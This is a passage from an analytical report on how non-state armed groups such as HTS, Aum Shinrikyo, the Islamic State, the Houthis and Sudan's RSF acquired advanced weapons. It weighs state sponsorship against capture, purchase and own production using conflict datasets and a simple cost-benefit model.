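Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group once aligned with al-Qaeda, got further with drones. It ruled Idlib, in north-western Syria, and led the offensive that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force* (Dass, 2024) cites an estimate that HTS's drone unit, the Shaheen (Falcon) Brigade, carried out as many as 20 strikes a day during the advance. The brigade hit tanks, artillery, helicopters and troop gatherings, and reportedly killed the head of military security in the city of Hama.

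HTS mainly used small quadcopters and larger winged drones. The quadcopters either dropped bombs or flew into their targets, with a pilot steering by live video. The winged drones could carry much more explosive over a greater distance. *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald, 2024) gives an estimated range of up to 50 km for the rocket-propelled type, but some HTS drones may have flown farther. In October 2023, drones killed more than 100 people at a military academy in Homs, roughly 100 km from HTS territory. The government blamed "armed terrorist organizations", and most observers thought HTS was responsible. If they are right, either HTS already had drones with about twice that range or someone launched them from closer by.

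Small HTS teams assembled the group's drones in houses, garages and converted schools. They used purchased kits and parts, many of them probably Chinese and bought through third parties, and 3D-printed the parts that were hard to get. HTS engineers based the winged drones on Russian and Iranian models that the group had captured. An HTS commander says production began in 2019, though Dass thinks the unit had been experimenting for about ten years.

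In *Falcon drones, rockets and night-vision snipers*, HTS commanders told Trew that they had also made mortars, artillery rockets and sights for fighting at night. They spoke just after their victory and had good reason to stress their self-reliance, but videos of the workshops and years of earlier attacks support at least their claim to have made drones.

The best-known report of foreign help is Ignatius (2024), *Ukraine Helped Syrian Rebels Deliver Blow to Russia*, which cites unnamed sources who said that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 small attack drones to Idlib four or five weeks earlier. Ukraine had a clear motive, since Russia was Assad's ally. But in January 2026 Kyiv's ambassador to Iraq told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that Ukraine had never provided any weapons to HTS and that the story was Russian disinformation. Neither account is backed by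 public proof. A government would probably deny such an operation even if it had happened, so the denial is weak evidence.

Even if the report is true, the help came about five years after production began, so it can't explain how HTS learned to make drones. It could have mattered more in the offensive, which lasted less than two weeks. At 20 strikes a day, 150 single-use drones would have lasted a little over a week. But Ignatius reports that Western intelligence sources thought Ukraine's role in Assad's fall was modest. McDonald attributes the victory mainly to the professional training of HTS's forces and the weakness of the government and its allies.

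Turkey's role is harder to judge. It listed HTS as a terrorist organisation, but it kept troops in Idlib and in early 2020 fought to stop a government offensive there, largely to prevent another wave of refugees. HTS then had more than four years behind a mostly stable front line to build workshops and train pilots, although Russian aircraft still bombed the area and destroyed a drone factory in May 2023. Calling Turkey the sponsor of HTS's drones would go too far, because it was protecting the territory more than the group, but without Turkish troops HTS might have lost the place where it made them.

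### What Aum Shinrikyo's money bought

In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, set out to make a far deadlier weapon, the nerve agent sarin, by the tonne and without a state sponsor. The group had thousands of followers, a lot of money and some young scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war.

Aum Shinrikyo used sarin it had made itself in an attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, which killed eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. The group's own production gave it a leap in capability, since hardly any other non-state group has made and used a nerve agent.

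But Aum achieved far less than it had planned. Its main plant, which cost millions of dollars, never produced sarin on the intended scale. The group expected police raids, so it attacked Tokyo with a poor-quality batch made in a hurry. Its attempts to use biological weapons killed no one. A month after the Tokyo attack, two American extremists with very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from fertiliser.

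Aum could recruit chemists, but they had never run a plant of this kind and had nobody to teach them. The group also had to work secretly in a country at peace, without the room to test and the help from Iran that Hamas's rocket-makers had. A sponsor might have given Aum experienced teachers and a safe place to experiment, though few governments would have wanted to arm a group that hoped for the end of the world.

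### Weapons from the enemy's stores

Groups capture weapons much more often than they make them. Jackson says that writing about modern wars and globalisation has focused on the cross-border arms trade and neglected the weapons rebels take at home. He thinks taking arms from the government is especially important early in a conflict. This makes sense, because a new group seldom has the money or reputation to attract a foreign supplier.

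A study of jihadist groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, supports him. According to allAfrica's *Where Do Jihadist Groups in the Sahel Get Their Weapons?*, Conflict Armament Research examined more than 700 weapons that government forces had recovered between 2015 and 2023. At least 20 per cent had come from the national armies of eight African countries. The newer weapons came "mainly, if not exclusively," from attacks on Sahelian forces. The investigators found no evidence that foreign governments or the leaders of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had supplied weapons directly from outside the central Sahel.

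The article calls such looting the main source of the groups' weapons, but the 20 per cent figure doesn't prove that. The true share could be higher, since investigators can't trace every old rifle to the army that lost it, but many older weapons had passed from one illegal owner to another. The sample included only rifles, machine guns, grenade launchers and mortars, so it can't test the claim about advanced weapons.

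The quality of captured weapons usually depends on how well equipped the losing army was. The Sahel's armies had few missiles to lose, whereas Syrian rebels found Kornet anti-tank missiles at Yabroud and the Houthis inherited Scud ballistic missiles in Sanaa. Capture can therefore greatly improve a group's arsenal, but mainly when the group fights a well-equipped state.

When a state collapses, its weapons can also reach groups in other countries. Gaddafi's government had acquired about 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, by American estimates, when rebels overthrew it in 2011 and looters emptied many of its depots. Some of the government's weapons later reached Syria and Iraq, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017). In January 2014, jihadists in Egypt's Sinai desert shot down a military helicopter with a shoulder-fired missile, killing five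 soldiers. Many analysts suspect the missile came from Libya, though there is no public proof. If it did, a missile lost from Gaddafi's stocks brought down a military helicopter, which the IRA never managed with the similar missiles he gave it.

The Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014 and took huge quantities of equipment from the Iraqi army. Iraq's prime minister later said the army had lost 2,300 armoured Humvees in the city. But the haul seems to have supplied fewer of the group's guns than its fame suggests. Conflict Armament Research analysed more than 40,000 items recovered from the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017, including weapons, ammunition and bomb components. Only 3 per cent of the weapons and 13 per cent of the ammunition were in NATO calibres. Most of the rest were in Soviet-type calibres, which the Iraqi and Syrian armies also held, so these figures do not measure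 how much the group captured.

The most advanced captured equipment was also the hardest to use. In October 2014 a Syrian monitoring group reported that the Islamic State had flown captured fighter jets near Aleppo, with former Iraqi officers as instructors. There is no good evidence that it ever attacked anyone with them. A jet needs fuel, spare parts, a runway and trained crews, and capturing an air base provides only some of these.

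### Weapons meant for somebody else

Some of the Islamic State's best anti-tank weapons came from supplies that foreign sponsors had sent to other groups. The United States and Saudi Arabia bought weapons in eastern Europe and apparently supplied them to Syrian opposition forces, breaking promises to the sellers not to pass them on. Many of these weapons ended up with the Islamic State. In the fastest case that Conflict Armament Research documented, a guided anti-tank missile reached Islamic State forces in Iraq within two months of leaving a factory in the European Union, after passing through the United States and then a party to the Syrian war.

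The investigators judged that these supplies gave the group far more and far better weapons than it could have captured from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. Nearly 40 per cent of the anti-armour rockets of two common types that they found with the Islamic State in Iraq dated from 2014 or later.

The Islamic State's anti-tank weapons complicate both sides of the argument. The United States and Saudi Arabia did not sponsor the group, so a dataset of whether states armed it should record "no". But the group would have had fewer modern anti-tank weapons if no state had armed any Syrian rebels. Even a strict record of who sponsored whom will miss some effects of sponsorship, because a sponsor can't control what happens to a missile after delivery.

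### Cronin's thesis and the drone market

In *Power to the People* (2020), the American terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin gives a general reason to expect more groups to arm themselves without states. She distinguishes between closed and open technological innovation. Under closed innovation, governments tightly controlled the most important military inventions of the mid-twentieth century, such as nuclear weapons, so only states could use them. Under open innovation, companies develop much of today's technology for ordinary customers, and anyone can buy it, alter it and combine it with other products. Her main historical examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She argues that violent groups usually adopt tools that are cheap, simple and easy to carry, even when more advanced ones exist.

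The Kalashnikov is a weaker example than dynamite of groups arming themselves without a sponsor, because the Soviet Union gave rifles and production rights to its allies. Commercial drones are a much better example. The Islamic State and HTS both bought most of what they needed, and Dass notes that rebels in Myanmar also use drones to drop explosives and 3D printers to make parts.

In August 2025 a drone attack on a police helicopter in north-western Colombia killed at least 12 officers, and the government blamed fighters who had rejected FARC's peace agreement. In January 2026 a drone attack targeted the provincial government building in Aleppo during fighting between Kurdish forces and the new Syrian government's side. Rudaw reported that social media posts claimed, without proof, that the drone was one of those Ukraine had supposedly given HTS. Even groups with sponsors, such as Hezbollah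 and the Houthis, now buy from the same market as groups without them.

Non-state groups could buy aircraft before cheap drones existed. In March 2007 the Tamil Tigers bombed an air base beside Sri Lanka's main international airport, using light civilian aircraft they had smuggled into the country. The base was more than 200 km from the territory they held, and the attack killed three airmen. India had trained the Tigers in the 1980s but had long since turned against them. The aircraft needed trained pilots and could carry only small bombs, and the Tigers made only a handful of raids before their defeat in 2009.

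### Which targets do they open?

Cronin's thesis implies that groups without sponsors should be able to hit targets they could not hit before, even if a commercial drone cannot do everything a missile can. The record shows that they can, to a limited extent.

| Target | Clearest case without a sponsor's weapons | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and supply dumps near the front | Islamic State, 2016–17 | Shop-bought quadcopters |
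| Officers and command posts behind the front | HTS, 2024 | Video-guided and winged drones |
| A military academy about 100 km away | Probably HTS, 2023 | Winged drones |
| A police helicopter | Colombian rebels, 2025 | Drone |
| An air base over 200 km away | Tamil Tigers, 2007 | Light civilian aircraft |
| A city 1,000 km away | No clear case | The Houthis used Iranian-designed missiles and drones |
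| A moving warship far offshore | No clear case | Hezbollah used an anti-ship missile from a state |
| Military aircraft at high altitude | No clear case | The Houthis used Iranian and former army missiles |

(The second row leaves open whether Ukraine supplied some of the smaller drones in 2024. HTS had been making its own for years.)

The first five rows are serious evidence against the claim that groups need a sponsor to hit new targets. For soldiers near a front line, a cheap drone can change the war more than a ballistic missile that hits a distant city. HTS overthrew a government, although its drones were only part of the reason.

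The last three rows support the claim. Hitting a distant city takes a large engine, a lot of fuel and navigation that works despite jamming. Attacking a ship or a high-flying aircraft requires finding and tracking it. Civilian products help with some of these tasks, but the groups that have done them reliably all had a state's missiles or designs, or an army's old stocks.

Groups will probably become able to build more advanced weapons without a sponsor. Much of what goes into a Houthi drone with a range of about 200 km can be bought openly, and HTS showed that a group can develop designs from captured drones without Iran's help. The next such weapon may therefore be a drone that can hit a fixed building several hundred kilometres away. Hitting moving targets and building large ballistic missiles look much harder.

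### Other people's factories

All of these groups depended on industrial manufacturers. Russia and China together made more than half of the weapons and ammunition that Conflict Armament Research documented in the Islamic State's possession. HTS needed foreign motors and electronics, and McDonald reports that shortages and sanctions made them harder to buy.

The fact that some state's industry made the captured missiles, or licensed the factories that made the chips, does not show that the state sponsored the group using them. If every factory counted as a sponsor, even the fertiliser in the IRA's home-made bombs would be evidence of state support.

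A group without a sponsor doesn't depend on a government's continued support to keep fighting, but if it needs foreign goods, others can try to cut them off. The Islamic State may have been vulnerable to this. Conflict Armament Research found that several of its supply chains ran through the same few families and companies near the Turkish border, and that many of their purchases were unusual enough for a seller or bank to notice.

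## Across many conflicts, how often does the leap come from a state?

The Islamic State and HTS made leaps with drones they had bought or built, while Hezbollah and the Houthis made most of theirs with Iran's help. Researchers tend to study such groups because their weapons were unusual, so finding out which route is more common requires data on many conflicts. No existing dataset records how each group first got each kind of advanced weapon, but several record part of this information.

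### Who received weapons from outside

UCDP's external support data, which have the widest coverage, record who helped each side in every active conflict in each year from 1975 to 2017, and what support they gave. In *Governments’ and rebel groups’ armaments and their impact on civil conflict*, Mehltretter (2025) counts 518 rebel groups in these data, 227 of which received weapons from outside in at least one year of fighting. UCDP's researchers found no such deliveries to the other 291 (56 per cent).

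The figure of 227 overstates how many groups were armed by states, because it includes groups that got their weapons from another armed group. It also doesn't show what they received. The *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook* (Meier 2022) puts a crate of cartridges and a shipment of guided missiles in the same category, "weapons".

The same rules put some help with weapons under other headings. Teaching a group to build rockets counts as training, and paying for arms that someone else delivers counts as funding. A group whose sponsor gave it only know-how would have no entry under weapons. The data are complete only for years with at least 25 battle deaths. Meier notes that much support comes before or after those years, so a sponsor that armed a group before a war may be missing.

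*Historical trends in external support in civil wars*, by Karlén, gives a higher figure, based on an earlier version of the data that ended in 2009. Foreign states supplied weapons in 54 per cent of conflict-years (one conflict in one year). But this includes weapons for governments, which are often the side that receives help. Karlén finds that very few rebel groups received state support after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while support for governments rose sharply.

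### How many groups have heavy weapons?

For the Rebels' Armament Dataset, Mehltretter and his assistants looked for evidence on the arms of 345 groups and found some for 270. At least 125 of the 270, or 46 per cent, had a major weapon such as a tank, a howitzer or an aircraft. That is more than earlier writers had assumed, but most of these groups had few such weapons, and only 36 had a hundred or more. The dataset records tanks in 63 groups and aircraft in 28.

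The larger numbers may be unreliable. UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, gets the top score for tanks, which means 1,000 or more, but it almost certainly never had that many. Mehltretter warns that separate reports may describe the same weapons, and he had to estimate quantities for many reports that gave none.

The dataset contains much less about how the groups got their weapons. Only 5.3 per cent of its 10,665 entries concern a transfer, and this figure doesn't measure the share of weapons that sponsors supplied. More than 40 per cent of the entries come from seizures by police or soldiers, who can photograph a captured gun without knowing who supplied it.

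Mehltretter therefore made an indirect comparison between each group's weapons and the share of its years at war in which UCDP had recorded outside support. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation with major weapons was 0.27 for outside deliveries of weapons and 0.36 for outside support of any kind. It was 0.34 for the number of troops in the group, so a group's size predicts its major weapons about as well as outside support does.

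These correlations are fairly weak. They would be stronger if states were nearly the only source of heavy weapons, though errors in both datasets also weaken them. They also can't show how many of the 125 groups had state support, or whether the supporting states sent the tanks.

An older and much smaller study, published by Sislin and colleagues in 1998, did separate the routes by which groups got weapons. According to Mehltretter, it covered 49 ethnic conflicts of the 1990s and identified the sources of weapons in 38. Groups imported weapons in 31 conflicts, captured them or otherwise obtained them locally in 19, and made their own in 7. Some groups used more than one route, and imports included purchases as well as gifts from sponsors.

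By contrast, Sislin and colleagues attributed the heavy weapons they found in 11 conflicts to stocks that leaked when a state collapsed or nearly did, as in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yugoslavia. If state sponsors were the main source of advanced weapons, the opposite pattern would be more likely, with rifles found locally and tanks sent from abroad. But the sample is small, and in at least one case, Rwanda, it was the government that had the heavy weapons. It was also unusually easy to take over an army's equipment in the 1990s.

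### What happened when superpower aid ended

The end of the Cold War offers a rough test, because many rebel groups lost a sponsor within a few years for reasons unrelated to how well they were fighting. Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells used this test in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010), a study of 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004.

They sorted the wars by how the two sides fought. In guerrilla wars, weaker rebels avoid open battle with a stronger army. In conventional wars, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines. In the remaining wars, both sides are poorly armed and neither has much of an army.

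| Type of war | Share during the Cold War | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla | 66% | 26% |
| Conventional | 28% | 48% |
| Both sides poorly armed | 6% | 26% |

Kalyvas and Balcells argue that the superpowers' weapons, money, training and revolutionary doctrine had allowed many rebels to keep up long guerrilla wars. The fall in guerrilla wars and the rise in wars between two poorly armed sides both fit that argument. Many of the wars between poorly armed sides were in African states whose governments had also lost aid.

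The rise in conventional wars is harder to reconcile with the idea that heavy weapons come mainly from sponsors, because rebels need such weapons to hold a front line and superpower aid had just collapsed. Many of the new conventional wars took place in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, where separatists took over parts of dissolving armies. Some separatists also had a new sponsor in a neighboring state. Serbia helped the Bosnian Serbs, for instance, which makes it difficult to separate the weapons they took from the old army from those a state gave them.

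Mehltretter's data begin too late to show the change itself. The average level of major weapons in the data fell at first and then rose again in the 2010s, but there is little evidence for any single year.

### Guided missiles

Data on tanks and howitzers are a poor guide to the weapons that have mattered most to Hezbollah and the Houthis. The best count of guided weapons comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which lists known international transfers of major weapons, including portable missiles, which the Rebels' Armament Dataset classifies as light weapons.

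According to Mehltretter, only 291 of the 56,199 transfers in the 2021 version went to non-state groups. These transfers reached 51 groups between 1954 and 2019. Just over half were missiles, mainly shoulder-fired anti-aircraft and anti-tank types, and 39 of the groups received missiles. Nearly a third of these transfers went to two recipients, Hezbollah and the Afghan mujahideen who fought the Soviet Union.

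In 2012, the political scientist Matthew Moore used SIPRI's list to study such deliveries and found that wars became deadlier when rebels imported more major weapons. His study can't show what share of rebels' heavy weapons came from states, because the list covers international transfers and leaves out weapons that rebels captured or made. His finding is also in doubt, because Mehltretter thinks the list misses most deliveries to rebels and reports that Mehrl and Thurner found serious problems in Moore's coding.

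Experts have disagreed even about whether guided missiles are rare among armed groups. Mehltretter cites two books from 2007, one in which Mike Bourne wrote that weapons such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles reach non-state groups "comparatively rarely", and another in which Matt Schroeder listed many groups that had used them against aircraft. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, has published many studies of weapons in rebel hands, including guided missiles, but Mehltretter could seldom link those weapons to a particular group.

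His own data support Schroeder. About a fifth of all entries are for missile, rocket and grenade launchers, spread over many groups. But the category also includes the rocket-propelled grenade, one of the most common weapons in civil wars. SIPRI's count of 39 groups is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

### Ten weapons, counted twice

No dataset records how each leap came about, so the table below traces the earliest well-known use of ten kinds of weapon by an armed group anywhere. An obscure group may have used some of them earlier. The last column shows whether any group has since obtained the weapon without a sponsor.

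| Weapon | First known use | How the group got it | Any group without a sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | PAIGC, Guinea-Bissau, 1973 | Finished, from the Soviet Union | Probably, in Sinai, 2014 |
| Guided anti-tank missile | Uncertain, probably 1970s | Finished; the likely first users all had state suppliers | Syrian rebels, 2013 |
| Vehicle-mounted anti-aircraft missile | Polisario, Western Sahara, 1981 | Finished, from Libya or Algeria | Houthis, from army stocks |
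| Nerve agent | Aum Shinrikyo, 1994 | Own production | Aum Shinrikyo |
| Ballistic missile | Southern separatists, Yemen, 1994 | Leakage, when the army split | The same separatists |
| Anti-ship missile | Hezbollah, 2006 | Finished, from Iran | No clear case |
| Attack drone with a range of 100 km or more | Hezbollah, 2006 | Finished, from Iran | Probably HTS, 2023 |
| Armed quadcopter | Several groups in Syria and Iraq, 2016 | Bought and adapted | Islamic State |
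| Remote-controlled explosive boat | Houthis, 2017 | Local hull, guidance parts linked to Iran | No clear case |
| Land-attack cruise missile | Houthis, by 2019 | Iranian design, finished or in parts | No clear case |

State sponsors supplied five of the ten weapons in finished form, or six if Iran sent the first cruise missiles complete. Counting weapons that depended on a sponsor's parts or know-how brings the total to seven, including the explosive boat and the cruise missile. Of the other three, one leaked, one came from shops and one came from the group's own laboratory.

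Several of the entries need explanation. PAIGC, which was fighting for independence from Portugal, shot down several Portuguese aircraft within weeks of first using its missiles. Polisario, which was fighting Morocco, shot down Moroccan aircraft that shoulder-fired missiles could not easily reach. Israel shot down Hezbollah's attack drones in 2006 before they reached a target. If only successful attacks counted, the attack-drone row would go to the Houthis, about a decade later, and would move from the strict count to the wider one.

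The row for ballistic missiles depends on who counts as an armed group. In May 1994, leaders in southern Yemen declared independence, and forces loyal to them fired Scuds at Sanaa. The missiles had belonged to the former South Yemen, which had united with the north four years earlier. No other country recognised the new state, so its forces were an armed group, but they had officers, bases and crews that already knew how to fire Scuds.

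The choice of weapons also affects the result. Including bomber aircraft would have added a case without a sponsor, because Mexican rebels bought a biplane in California in 1913, smuggled it over the border and used it to attack government gunboats off Guaymas with home-made bombs. Britain supplied plastic explosive to resistance groups in occupied Europe during the Second World War, so including that would have added a case with a sponsor. With only ten rows, the totals of five and seven are rough, but they suggest that states have supplied or enabled most first uses, though well short of all of them.

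The last column gives the claim less support. Groups have obtained, or probably obtained, seven of the ten weapons without a sponsor. For shoulder-fired and anti-tank missiles this took decades, because armies first had to acquire large stocks that rebels could capture or loot. Cheap electronics made it possible for drones. Of the three weapons without a clear case, the anti-ship missile is the most doubtful, because the one the Houthis used to badly damage a ship operated by the United Arab Emirates in October 2016 may have come from either Iran or Yemen's own navy.

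A sponsor's help seems to matter most while a weapon is new or scarce. A state can give a group a missile that the army it is fighting doesn't have and that isn't sold commercially. Without a sponsor, a group usually has to wait until the weapon is common.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

UCDP's support data and the Rebels' Armament Dataset both end before the war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began in April 2023. The RSF grew out of militias the government had used in Darfur, in western Sudan, and from 2017 it was legally part of the state's forces. It became a non-state armed group only when it fought the army, so it began the war with money, vehicles and weapons it had acquired as an official force.

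The RSF's best candidate for a capability leap is the long-range drone. In early 2025, researchers at Yale University found large drones in satellite images of Nyala airport, an RSF base in Darfur. On 4 May, drones began attacking Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government on the Red Sea. The attacks lasted several days and hit an air base, the civilian airport and fuel depots. The city is well over 1,000 km from Nyala and had largely escaped the war for two years. The army blamed the RSF, which did not publicly claim the attacks. Sudanese officials also accused the Emirates of carrying them out directly. If that is true, the attacks are not evidence of what the RSF itself could do.

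The RSF's air defences also seem to have improved. It had shoulder-fired missiles early in the war, and in October 2024 it shot down a large cargo plane over Darfur. In 2025 there were reports that it had a Chinese-made FK-2000, an air-defence system mounted on a lorry. There is less public evidence about the source of this system than about the sources of the RSF's other foreign weapons.

Most of the evidence about a sponsor points to the Emirates. In January 2024, United Nations experts on Sudan said there were credible reports that cargo planes from the Emirates were bringing weapons for the RSF to Amdjarass, in eastern Chad, several times a week. The experts later investigated Bulgarian mortar rounds from a captured RSF supply convoy. Bulgaria confirmed that it had exported such rounds to the Emirates and had not permitted their re-export. In May 2025, Amnesty International identified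 Chinese guided bombs and AH-4 howitzers in Sudan. It concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported them, because the Emirates was the only importer of the howitzer listed in SIPRI's records.

The Emirates deny arming either side. They say the flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital, and an Emirati official told Amnesty that the howitzer had been on the international market for nearly a decade. Sudan took the Emirates to the International Court of Justice, but in May 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the evidence.

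The Emirates' denial is weak for the mortar rounds and howitzers, because the Emirates are the only known link between the manufacturer and the RSF. The source of the drones is less certain. They were made in China, but satellite images can identify only the type of aircraft, not who supplied it. If the Emirates did supply them, the RSF belongs in the strict count, because it received finished weapons.

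### Which groups get counted

Libya and Iran, the sponsors in the best-known cases, were not equally active. Karlén ranks the states that most often supported a side in civil wars between 1975 and 2009. The United States comes first, followed by the Soviet Union (later Russia), China, Cuba, France, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Libya, Sudan and Britain. Libya is eighth, but Iran is not in the top ten, although it armed two of the groups most often cited as proof of what a sponsor can do. The ranking includes help to governments and ignores how much help each state gave, so Iran may have given more to fewer groups. Still, conclusions drawn mainly from Iran's partners may not hold for groups that other states armed.

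Obscure groups are also missing from the data on weapons. The 75 groups for which Mehltretter found nothing fought in conflicts with an average of 485 battle deaths, compared with 3,154 for the rest. UCDP's researchers rarely recorded outside support for these groups either. The groups may have had few weapons and no sponsor, or reporters may have paid them little attention. If reporters overlooked them, both datasets would miss the same groups, and the link between sponsorship and heavy weapons would look stronger than it is.

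Secrecy distorts the record in both directions. Sponsors hide their deliveries, which makes state transfers look rarer than they are. But governments also try to hide losses from their own depots, as Mehltretter points out, and a government that has lost missiles to rebels has a reason to blame a foreign enemy instead. Sislin and colleagues thought the press also paid more attention to international deliveries than to local ones.

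Another problem is that sponsors choose whom to help. Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011) find in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* that moderately strong groups are the most likely to get foreign support. Very weak groups offer a state little in return, and very strong ones have less need to accept a patron's conditions. If sponsors avoid the weakest groups, some of the difference between sponsored and unsponsored groups existed before any weapons arrived.

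Comparing sponsored groups with unsponsored ones would overstate the sponsor's role more for some weapons than for others. A large, well-organised group might eventually have captured artillery without a sponsor, but strength alone would not have given Hezbollah an anti-ship missile, because there was none in Lebanon to capture.

Most groups that receive weapons from outside probably never make this leap. UCDP's data include 227 groups that received arms, while SIPRI's list, which covers a longer period, has 51 that received major weapons. Even if SIPRI missed half of the groups, fewer than half of the 227 would have received a tank, a missile or anything comparable. SIPRI may well have missed more than that, since it relies mostly on official reports. Still, foreign support usually seems to bring more rifles and ammunition, along with training and perhaps a refuge across the border.

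This is consistent with the results for the ten weapons, because sponsors could be behind most leaps even if most sponsored groups never made one. A government that learns a group has found a sponsor can infer that the group will probably be better supplied, but not that it will get a missile that lets it hit new targets. That depends on which state is helping and what that state is willing to hand over.

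## Why do states arm such groups, and what do they hold back?

A government that arms rebels usually has much better weapons than it gives them. Libya had fighter jets and Scud missiles when it sent the IRA rifles, Semtex and ten SAM-7s. How much a sponsor's help strengthens a group therefore depends partly on what the sponsor withholds.

Most sponsors have strategic motives. Byman and colleagues found that states backing insurgents in the 1990s mainly wanted to gain regional influence or weaken a neighbouring rival. Shared religion, ethnicity or ideology mattered less often, and governments that helped their own kin usually also had a strategic aim. The great majority of these sponsors were neighbours of the country at war. Gaddafi, who armed the IRA during a quarrel with distant Britain, was unusual in this respect.

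### The principal-agent problem

A sponsor wants to hurt an enemy without sending its own army. Rebels suffer the casualties, cost less than regular troops and make it easier for the sponsor to deny involvement. But the arrangement creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The sponsor (the principal) delegates a job to an armed group (the agent) whose aims differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. Employers have the same problem with employees, but a sponsor can't go to court if the group breaks a secret arms agreement.

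Groups that want weapons exaggerate their strength and loyalty to potential sponsors. Once armed, they may hoard the weapons, sell them, use them against rival rebels or kill civilians whom the sponsor wanted left alone. Sponsors respond by choosing groups carefully, setting conditions, monitoring them and handing over supplies a little at a time.

The American partnership with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) shows how far such control can go. In 2015 the United States wanted ground troops to fight the Islamic State, and the best available force was the YPG, a Kurdish militia with close ties to the PKK, which was at war with America's ally Turkey. According to *Making stars align*, a study of the partnership, the American conditions barred the YPG from moving towards autonomy, fighting Turkey, associating with the PKK, cooperating with the Assad government or violating human rights. General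 Raymond Thomas also told the YPG's leaders to change their "brand", and about a day later they adopted the name Syrian Democratic Forces. That night American aircraft dropped 50 tons of ammunition for them.

The conditions only partly worked. American officers kept asking commanders to remove PKK symbols, and commanders usually did, but soon after the SDF took Raqqa in October 2017, huge posters of the PKK's leader appeared in the city centre. Officers could see the posters, but they would have had much more trouble finding out that a commander had sold a missile.

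A sponsor can also help found a group, as Iran did with Hezbollah. By one count, foreign states helped create about one in six of the rebel groups active between 1990 and 2019. But a group that depends on a sponsor early on may not obey it later. Laurent Kabila was an obscure guerrilla leader until Rwanda and Uganda sent troops to help him overthrow the government of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When he became less responsive to them as president, they tried to remove him too. Byman and colleagues think the attempt would have succeeded if Zimbabwe, Angola and others had not intervened.

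### Which groups do states choose?

Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham treat sponsorship as a bargain that both the state and the rebel group have to want. Earlier work had mostly compared whole civil wars, but their 2011 study used data on individual rebel groups since the Second World War. They found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to get support. Support was also more likely if a group had a sympathetic population in other countries, or if the government it was fighting had an international rival or foreign help of its own. In data they published later, roughly half of rebel groups had support from a foreign government.

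These results fit the principal-agent account fairly well. A rival of the government gains more from the rebels' attacks, and a state with ethnic kin among the rebels may find it easier to learn what they are doing.

*Rivalry and state support of non-state armed groups (NAGs), 1946-2001* (Maoz and Akça, 2012) covers 175 armed groups and 83 states that supported them. In its model, a state decides whether to arm a rival's rebels based on how dissatisfied it is with the status quo and how much retaliation it expects. The data supported the model. Rivalry made states more likely to cooperate with armed groups, and that cooperation made the rivalry more likely to escalate. Because each affects the other, simply comparing rivals with other states would overstate how much rivalry causes sponsorship.

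San-Akca's *States in Disguise* later extended this work to 455 groups. She argues that states and rebels choose each other deliberately, because they share enemies, material interests or ideas. A review of the book in Insight Turkey contrasts this with the view that rebels simply end up in a neighbouring country because it is close or too weak to expel them. However, San-Akca also counts some unintended, "de facto" support.

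This research can't show what sponsors hold back, because a dataset seldom records that a group asked for missiles and the sponsor refused.

### A simple model of the sponsor's decision

Suppose a sponsor gives a weapon only if it expects to gain more than it risks:

G > (p × R) + (m × M)

G is the expected gain from the group's use of the weapon. p is the chance that the enemy identifies the sponsor, and R is the damage from the retaliation that follows. m is the chance that the group misuses the weapon, such as by selling it, losing it or firing it at the wrong target, and M is the resulting harm to the sponsor. The numbers below are invented, and the points are arbitrary units.

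| Weapon | G | p | R | m | M | Expected cost | Does the sponsor give it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A load of rifles | 5 | 60% | 2 | 30% | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | 20 | 70% | 15 | 20% | 40 | 18.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| A nuclear weapon | 200 | 90% | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |

For the rifles, the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 plus 0.3 × 1, or 1.5 points, against a gain of 5. Even if identification and misuse were both certain, the loss would be only 3 points, and the sponsor would still have a net gain. Rifles are so common that one more shipment does little to provoke an enemy, and its theft would do the sponsor little harm.

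The nuclear weapon fails by a huge margin, and would fail even in perfect secrecy. If nobody could trace the bomb, p would be zero, but the risk of misuse alone would subtract 1,000 points, against a gain of 200. If the group were perfectly obedient instead, the chance of identification would have to be below 2 per cent for the sponsor to come out ahead.

The decision on the missiles is close. If the chance of misuse rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the expected loss becomes 20.5 and the sponsor refuses. Governments are therefore likely to hesitate and change their minds most often over weapons like these, because a small change in their estimates can reverse the decision.

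The model also implies that identifying a sponsor deters it only if the punishment is severe enough. Investigators have repeatedly traced Houthi weapons to Iran, but Iran has continued to send them, presumably because it thought it could bear the consequences.

Governments don't actually do this calculation. They may also keep a weapon because their own army is short of it, which the model doesn't include. The values of p and m are not fixed either. A sponsor can reduce the risk of misuse by sending only a few missiles, or by sending its own crew to fire them.

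### Stingers for the Afghan mujahideen

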